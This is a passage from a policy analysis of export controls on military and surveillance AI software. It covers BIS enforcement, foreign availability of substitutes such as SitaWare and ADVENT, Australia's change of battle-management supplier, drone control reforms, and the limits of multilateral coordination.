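BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its annual report. Officials made 97 per cent of these checks after the goods had shipped, to confirm that the buyer had received the goods and was using them as promised. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it made roughly one check for every 17 applications.

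This kind of visit works better for hardware than for software. An officer can find a server, read its serial number and see which building it is in, but finding a licensed copy of a fusion program on the right computer doesn't show whether the buyer has given another copy to its army. BIS and other agencies can also stop goods on their way out, and according to the report, there were 705 detentions and 232 seizures that year. They can't do this with a file that the buyer has already downloaded.

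SIPRI notes that exporters need good control over their data, and over who can open it, to comply with rules on intangible transfers. An auditor would want to see the records of that control. BIS can demand them from an American company, which is probably how an investigation into a data vendor would proceed. It would have much more trouble getting them from a foreign reseller, and a freelance engineer may not have kept any.

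Budgets and staffing limit the number of such audits. Digital forensics requires specialists, and one case can involve years of emails in two languages. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of its enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no number. It also reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. That increase is weak evidence of BIS's ability to find breaches, because Cadence alone accounted for 88 per cent of the civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year.

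Investigators also run short of time. The government normally has five years to bring a case. The defendants in the Keysight, Project Raven and Cadence cases all agreed to extend that deadline in return for some credit, but a supplier with no further business in the United States would have less reason to agree.

More staff at BIS would solve only part of the problem, because purpose-built battle-management software and most help with weapons fall under the State Department's rules. The State Department handled the Keysight and BAE cases. If a company sold a general platform under one agency's rules and a weapons module under the other's, the two agencies would have to share what they knew about it.

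Education might prevent more breaches than forensics would, since some people who export software or data do not realise they are exporting. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, about 15 per cent more than the year before, but people who have never heard of the rules are unlikely to enquire about them. Government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

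## Whether other suppliers would fill the gap

When one country refuses to supply a buyer, the effect depends on foreign availability, the extent to which the buyer can get an equivalent from another country. Congress made foreign availability a consideration in American export law with the Export Administration Acts of 1969 and 1979, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). As with spyware, a refusal delays the buyer only by the extra time needed to find or build a substitute of similar quality.

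Suppose the mid-sized state could have an American targeting system working in 18 months or a foreign one in 24. If it had to build its own, it would need six years, about as long as Ukraine took to build a useful version of Delta. An American refusal would then cost it:

24 − 18 = 6 months

If every foreign supplier also refused, the delay would be 72 − 18 = 54 months. The delay depends on the fastest supplier still willing to sell, so persuading four of five foreign suppliers to refuse would not lengthen it if the fifth was the fastest.

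### What happened with chip-making equipment

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, measures this kind of substitution for chip-making equipment. It uses monthly trade records from 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports to China of products under US controls with exports of other products and to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent because of the controls. Exports of chip-making equipment to China from other countries rose by an average of 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase appeared after about eight months and lasted.

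However, the study found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so foreign companies were not simply taking over lost American orders. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands until September. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, China's equipment imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries.

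Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the decline to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry. Similar ties could limit foreign suppliers of military software if their programs contain enough controlled American code to fall under US rules. Those rules probably would not cover a program built from open code and a company's own work.

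### Who sells surveillance AI?

Trade data are better for surveillance than for any other part of the application layer. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected announcements of international sales between 2008 and 2021, mainly of facial recognition. For the 2025 version, they started with 1,300 sources from a Carnegie Endowment report, 313 of which described deals. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies in that report and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. They used software to extract the details of each deal, and a person checked them.

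They found 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, about 15 per cent of the total, and the United States was second with 215, about 13 per cent. The other 34 exporters made the remaining 72 per cent. Germany, for example, came second to China in "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, Beraja and colleagues found that a typical exporter was about 36 percentage points less likely to have sold a given country surveillance AI than another advanced technology, such as robots or drones, while China was about 12 points more likely. They attribute the difference partly to contracts with Chinese police, which gave companies street-camera footage for training their models. In earlier research, they found that companies became more likely to export after winning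 such contracts. An American ban on data sales would not cut off that footage.

China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The researchers found no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in American exports of surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases did not rise before the unrest, which suggests that it prompted the buying.

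Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, of which 0.8 were with American suppliers, 2.2 with Chinese suppliers and 5.5 with suppliers from other countries. An American refusal to sell would therefore have affected fewer than one in ten of the average buyer's deals, and a joint refusal by the United States and China only about a third.

These figures count announcements, so they leave out secret contracts and may count a camera system for one bridge the same as a system for a whole city. The researchers knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals. The figures show that other sellers existed, but not whether a buyer turned away by one seller could get something equally good from another.

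#### Loans from Beijing

Chinese suppliers could sometimes offer finance as well as technology. *China's AI Exports Database* (Bouey, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of RAND and the research group AidData, lists 155 projects that used or enabled AI and had Chinese government support. They were in 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017 and were worth $4.5 billion, an average of $29 million each. They included infrastructure that could support AI later, so the total does not measure surveillance exports.

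Finance does not seem to explain China's tendency to sell surveillance AI to autocracies. A poor government might choose a Chinese system because it came with a loan, even if an American company offered a better one. But when Beraja and colleagues accounted for Chinese aid, the difference of 22 percentage points hardly changed.

### Who sells battle-management software?

The Danish company Systematic is one of the most widely used suppliers of battle-management software. It says that more than 50 nations, including the United States, use its SitaWare Headquarters program, and that NATO chose the program as the standard for land operations in 2024. Barton reported in *Austria signed for EUR73 million SitaWare BMS supply* that Austria signed a €73 million contract for the wider SitaWare family that year. France is now introducing the headquarters program across its army, according to Al Defaiya's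 *France Adopts Systematic’s Command & Control System SitaWare Headquarters* (2026).

Turkey's Havelsan sells ADVENT, which connects a warship's sensors and weapons and helps its crew decide how to use them. In a June 2025 interview for Naval News' *HAVELSAN to equip over 10 Indonesian warships with ADVENT Combat Management System*, a Havelsan vice-president said that navies in nine countries were using ADVENT and that more than ten Indonesian vessels had it. Army Recognition's *Havelsan unveils Advent-AI naval combat system* also lists Pakistan, Ukraine and Chile among ADVENT's users.

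In May 2026 Havelsan presented an AI layer for its ADVENT combat management system that is meant to detect unusual behaviour, classify ships despite jamming and predict how effective naval gunfire will be. Existing customers can get it through an update, according to Naval News' *HAVELSAN Unveils ADVENT-AI Combat Management System at SAHA 2026*. Indonesia could therefore add AI to its warships without buying American battle-management software, although American suppliers now need a licence to send the country advanced data-centre chips. These descriptions of the AI layer come from Havelsan, and it is too early to know how well it works at sea.

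Israel signed a record $19.2 billion of defence export contracts in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The ministry's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) attributes 7 per cent of this (about $1.3 billion) to command, intelligence and communication systems, and 2 per cent (about $0.4 billion) to intelligence, information and cyber systems. The total for battle-management software is unknown because the first category includes more than software, and some targeting software may be part of missile or radar contracts.

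The director general of Israel's defence ministry credited the country's record defence exports in 2025 partly to a reform "to reduce regulation and open new markets" (JNS, *Israel defense exports hit record $19.2 billion in 2025*). Israel therefore seems unlikely to join broad new controls on military software. But it cut its list of countries approved for cyber exports in 2021, so it may restrict a narrower product when foreign pressure is strong.

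China's role in this market is harder to judge. It has succeeded with surveillance AI, but that does not show that it can sell software for running a war. It has built frigates for Pakistan, presumably with Chinese combat software, but a buyer that wants to connect Western radars to its existing guns may find a Chinese product hard to integrate.

None of these products is an exact replacement for Maven.

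| Supplier | What it could offer the mid-sized state | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | A shared map, planning tools and a way to assign tasks | The state would probably need separate software to find targets in drone footage |
| Turkey | Software that connects sensors and weapons, with an AI layer | ADVENT is for ships |
| Israel | Battle-management software connected directly to weapons | Some buyers distrust Israeli software |
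| Ukraine | Delta, with source code for some partners | The first foreign user will not receive it until 2027 |
| China | Surveillance systems and perhaps command software for Chinese weapons | It may not connect easily to Western equipment |

### Australia changes supplier

Australia's army has replaced one foreign battle-management system with another. It had been using software from the Israeli company Elbit. The programme had cost A$1.44 billion by 2021, according to ADBR's *A little clarity around the Project LAND 200 Tranche 2 BMS*. The security approval for the version in use was due to expire on 30 June 2021, and Elbit had not finished the next version. The army withdrew the software in mid-May.

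The Australian Army had a substitute within weeks. Some Australian headquarters had used SitaWare since 2019, so the army bought more licences and planned to use the program in a large exercise that July. *Interim software solution for Australian Army's C2 system* (Kerr) reported that the chief of the army told a parliamentary committee the arrangement might last up to three years. It lasted five years. On 19 June 2026, Australia signed a A$98 million contract for SitaWare to become the first part of a permanent system, which *Australian Army to acquire Systematic's C2 system* (Majumdar) describes as a command-and-control system for the army.

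The army could therefore replace some of the old system's functions almost immediately, but took much longer to settle on a permanent successor. The old system was meant to reach individual vehicles, whereas the interim program was mainly for headquarters. The five years also include government reviews and a new procurement process, so the software did not cause all the delay.

Australia had advantages that a refused buyer might not have. It was already a Systematic customer, had close allies using the same program and could keep working with Elbit while it switched systems. The mid-sized state would have to start with a new supplier and might have nobody nearby to learn from.

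### Drones and the limits of an old control

The United States kept a control on some drones after foreign products had caught up. Until January 2026, American companies needed a licence to sell certain drones with less than an hour's endurance to any country except Australia, Britain and Canada. BIS then dropped the requirement for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, citing "broad foreign availability" in its Federal Register rule.

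BIS expected the January change to reduce licence applications by 30 a year, out of roughly 30,500. Either American companies had little interest in exporting these drones or their potential customers had already bought from someone else. By then the control caused little paperwork, but it probably delayed few buyers.

The August rule went further, raising the limit to three hours for most destinations and dropping resistance to wind gusts as a test. The change was partly commercial policy, since President Trump had ordered officials in June 2025 to make drone exports easier, so BIS was not a neutral judge of whether the old controls worked. But DLA Piper reported that on the day of the August rule, Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and parts, citing American dependence on foreign manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones. If Americans were buying so many foreign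 drones, other countries could presumably buy them too.

BIS kept stricter controls where it thought a sale could still make a difference. Drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres remain under missile controls, as do many agricultural drones that can spray large amounts of liquid. Short-endurance drones still face national security controls if they carry certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation equipment. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that BIS worried an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the valuable sensor.

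The same approach to military AI software would mean requiring export licenses only for the module that connects a general platform to weapons. This would work only while the module was harder to replace than the platform, and officials would have to keep checking that it still was.

BIS also tightened its guidance on drones made for armies. If a company adds even one feature for a military customer that it would leave out of a civilian version, it should check whether a stricter entry applies. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) notes that BIS added civilian drones and their software to the products covered by its military end-use rule. The end-use rule would not affect the mid-sized state, so its army could usually buy a short-endurance civilian drone from the United States without a licence.

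### Can governments refuse together?

A country that refuses alone gives up sales and may gain little delay. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that American controls leak important technology to China while also reducing American companies' incentive to invest. A joint refusal would leave fewer alternatives, but it becomes harder to arrange as the number of suppliers grows. If the United States refused a sale and five other governments each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing too, the chance that all five would refuse would be:

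0.8⁵ = 0.33

In practice governments influence one another, and agreements are meant to make their decisions less independent. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) points out that CoCom's rules were not binding and that, in one notorious breach, the Soviet Union obtained $17 million of Japanese machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

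Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, can normally add items only once a year, and Russia can block any addition. In their 2025 CSIS survey of allies' powers, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston say members cannot agree on politically sensitive items while Russia takes part. Some members therefore coordinate outside the arrangement, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

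Russia could veto a new entry on training data or general fusion software, but its veto matters less for purpose-built battle-management software, which is already on the munitions list. Each member still decides for itself whether to license a listed item, so Denmark and Turkey could reach opposite decisions about the same buyer under the same entry. China and Israel are not members, although Israel follows the lists voluntarily.

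Allies can also add items to their own lists without waiting for Wassenaar. EU law lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used this power for chip-making equipment in 2023. Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 kinds of equipment. Allen and Goldston conclude that when allies fail to match American controls, it is often because they lack political will or enforcement staff, not only because they lack legal power.

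The legal gap is more serious for services. The allies in the survey restricted their citizens' help to foreigners only when it concerned weapons of mass destruction, while the United States also restricted help with advanced chip-making in China. The survey concentrated on AI and chips, and some countries' arms laws may cover work on conventional weapons. Even so, an engineer from an allied country might be free to help the mid-sized state with a general fusion platform when an American would need permission.

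Some governments restrict such help in other ways. South Korea has repeatedly used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers. But those laws protect important national industries, and they might be hard to apply to an engineer who relies on open code and general experience.

Suppliers can also move their work abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis that found Japanese companies responded by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea. A software company could move more cheaply because it would not need a chemical plant. The United States can sometimes apply its rules to products made abroad in this way, but its allies generally cannot.

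### When a refusal may still be worthwhile

Supporters of controls can accept that substitutes exist and still expect a refusal to disrupt the buyer's plans somewhat. The substitute may recognise fewer targets, connect to fewer weapons or need more engineers to run it. The buyer may also have to retrain its staff and test the new system with its old equipment. These difficulties would be greatest for a buyer that wanted something close to Maven and smallest for one that needed only a shared map.

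Distrust can further reduce the number of suppliers that a buyer will accept. When Australia withdrew Elbit's software, media reports suggested that the army feared the software could secretly collect sensitive data. Elbit strongly rejected the suggestion, according to The New Daily's *Defence strips multi-billion-dollar Israeli technology over security concerns* (2021), and a senior defence official told parliament that nobody had found a backdoor. The suspicion alone might still have put off another customer. A state that distrusts both Chinese and Israeli software has fewer real alternatives than there are suppliers. Distrust of Washington, however, can help non-American suppliers such as Systematic, whose Australian representative emphasised that the army would own the software and the data in it.

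A supplier may also refuse a sale because it does not want to take part in what the buyer plans to do. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not end the programme, but Google's employees no longer had to work on it. A government can refuse for the same reason to approve a sale to a police force that is likely to use facial recognition against peaceful protesters. The Arms Trade Treaty likewise requires states to assess the risk of serious abuses even when the buyer could get the same weapons elsewhere.

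The argument that somebody else will sell also becomes self-fulfilling if every supplier accepts it. Denmark could sell because Turkey would, and Turkey because Israel would, even if all three would rather the buyer went without. One country's refusal will not solve this problem, but a country that was still making the sale would struggle to persuade the others to refuse. The case for refusing on principle is weaker if the buyer would turn to a supplier with fewer safeguards and the original supplier could have monitored the system and prevented some of the abuse.
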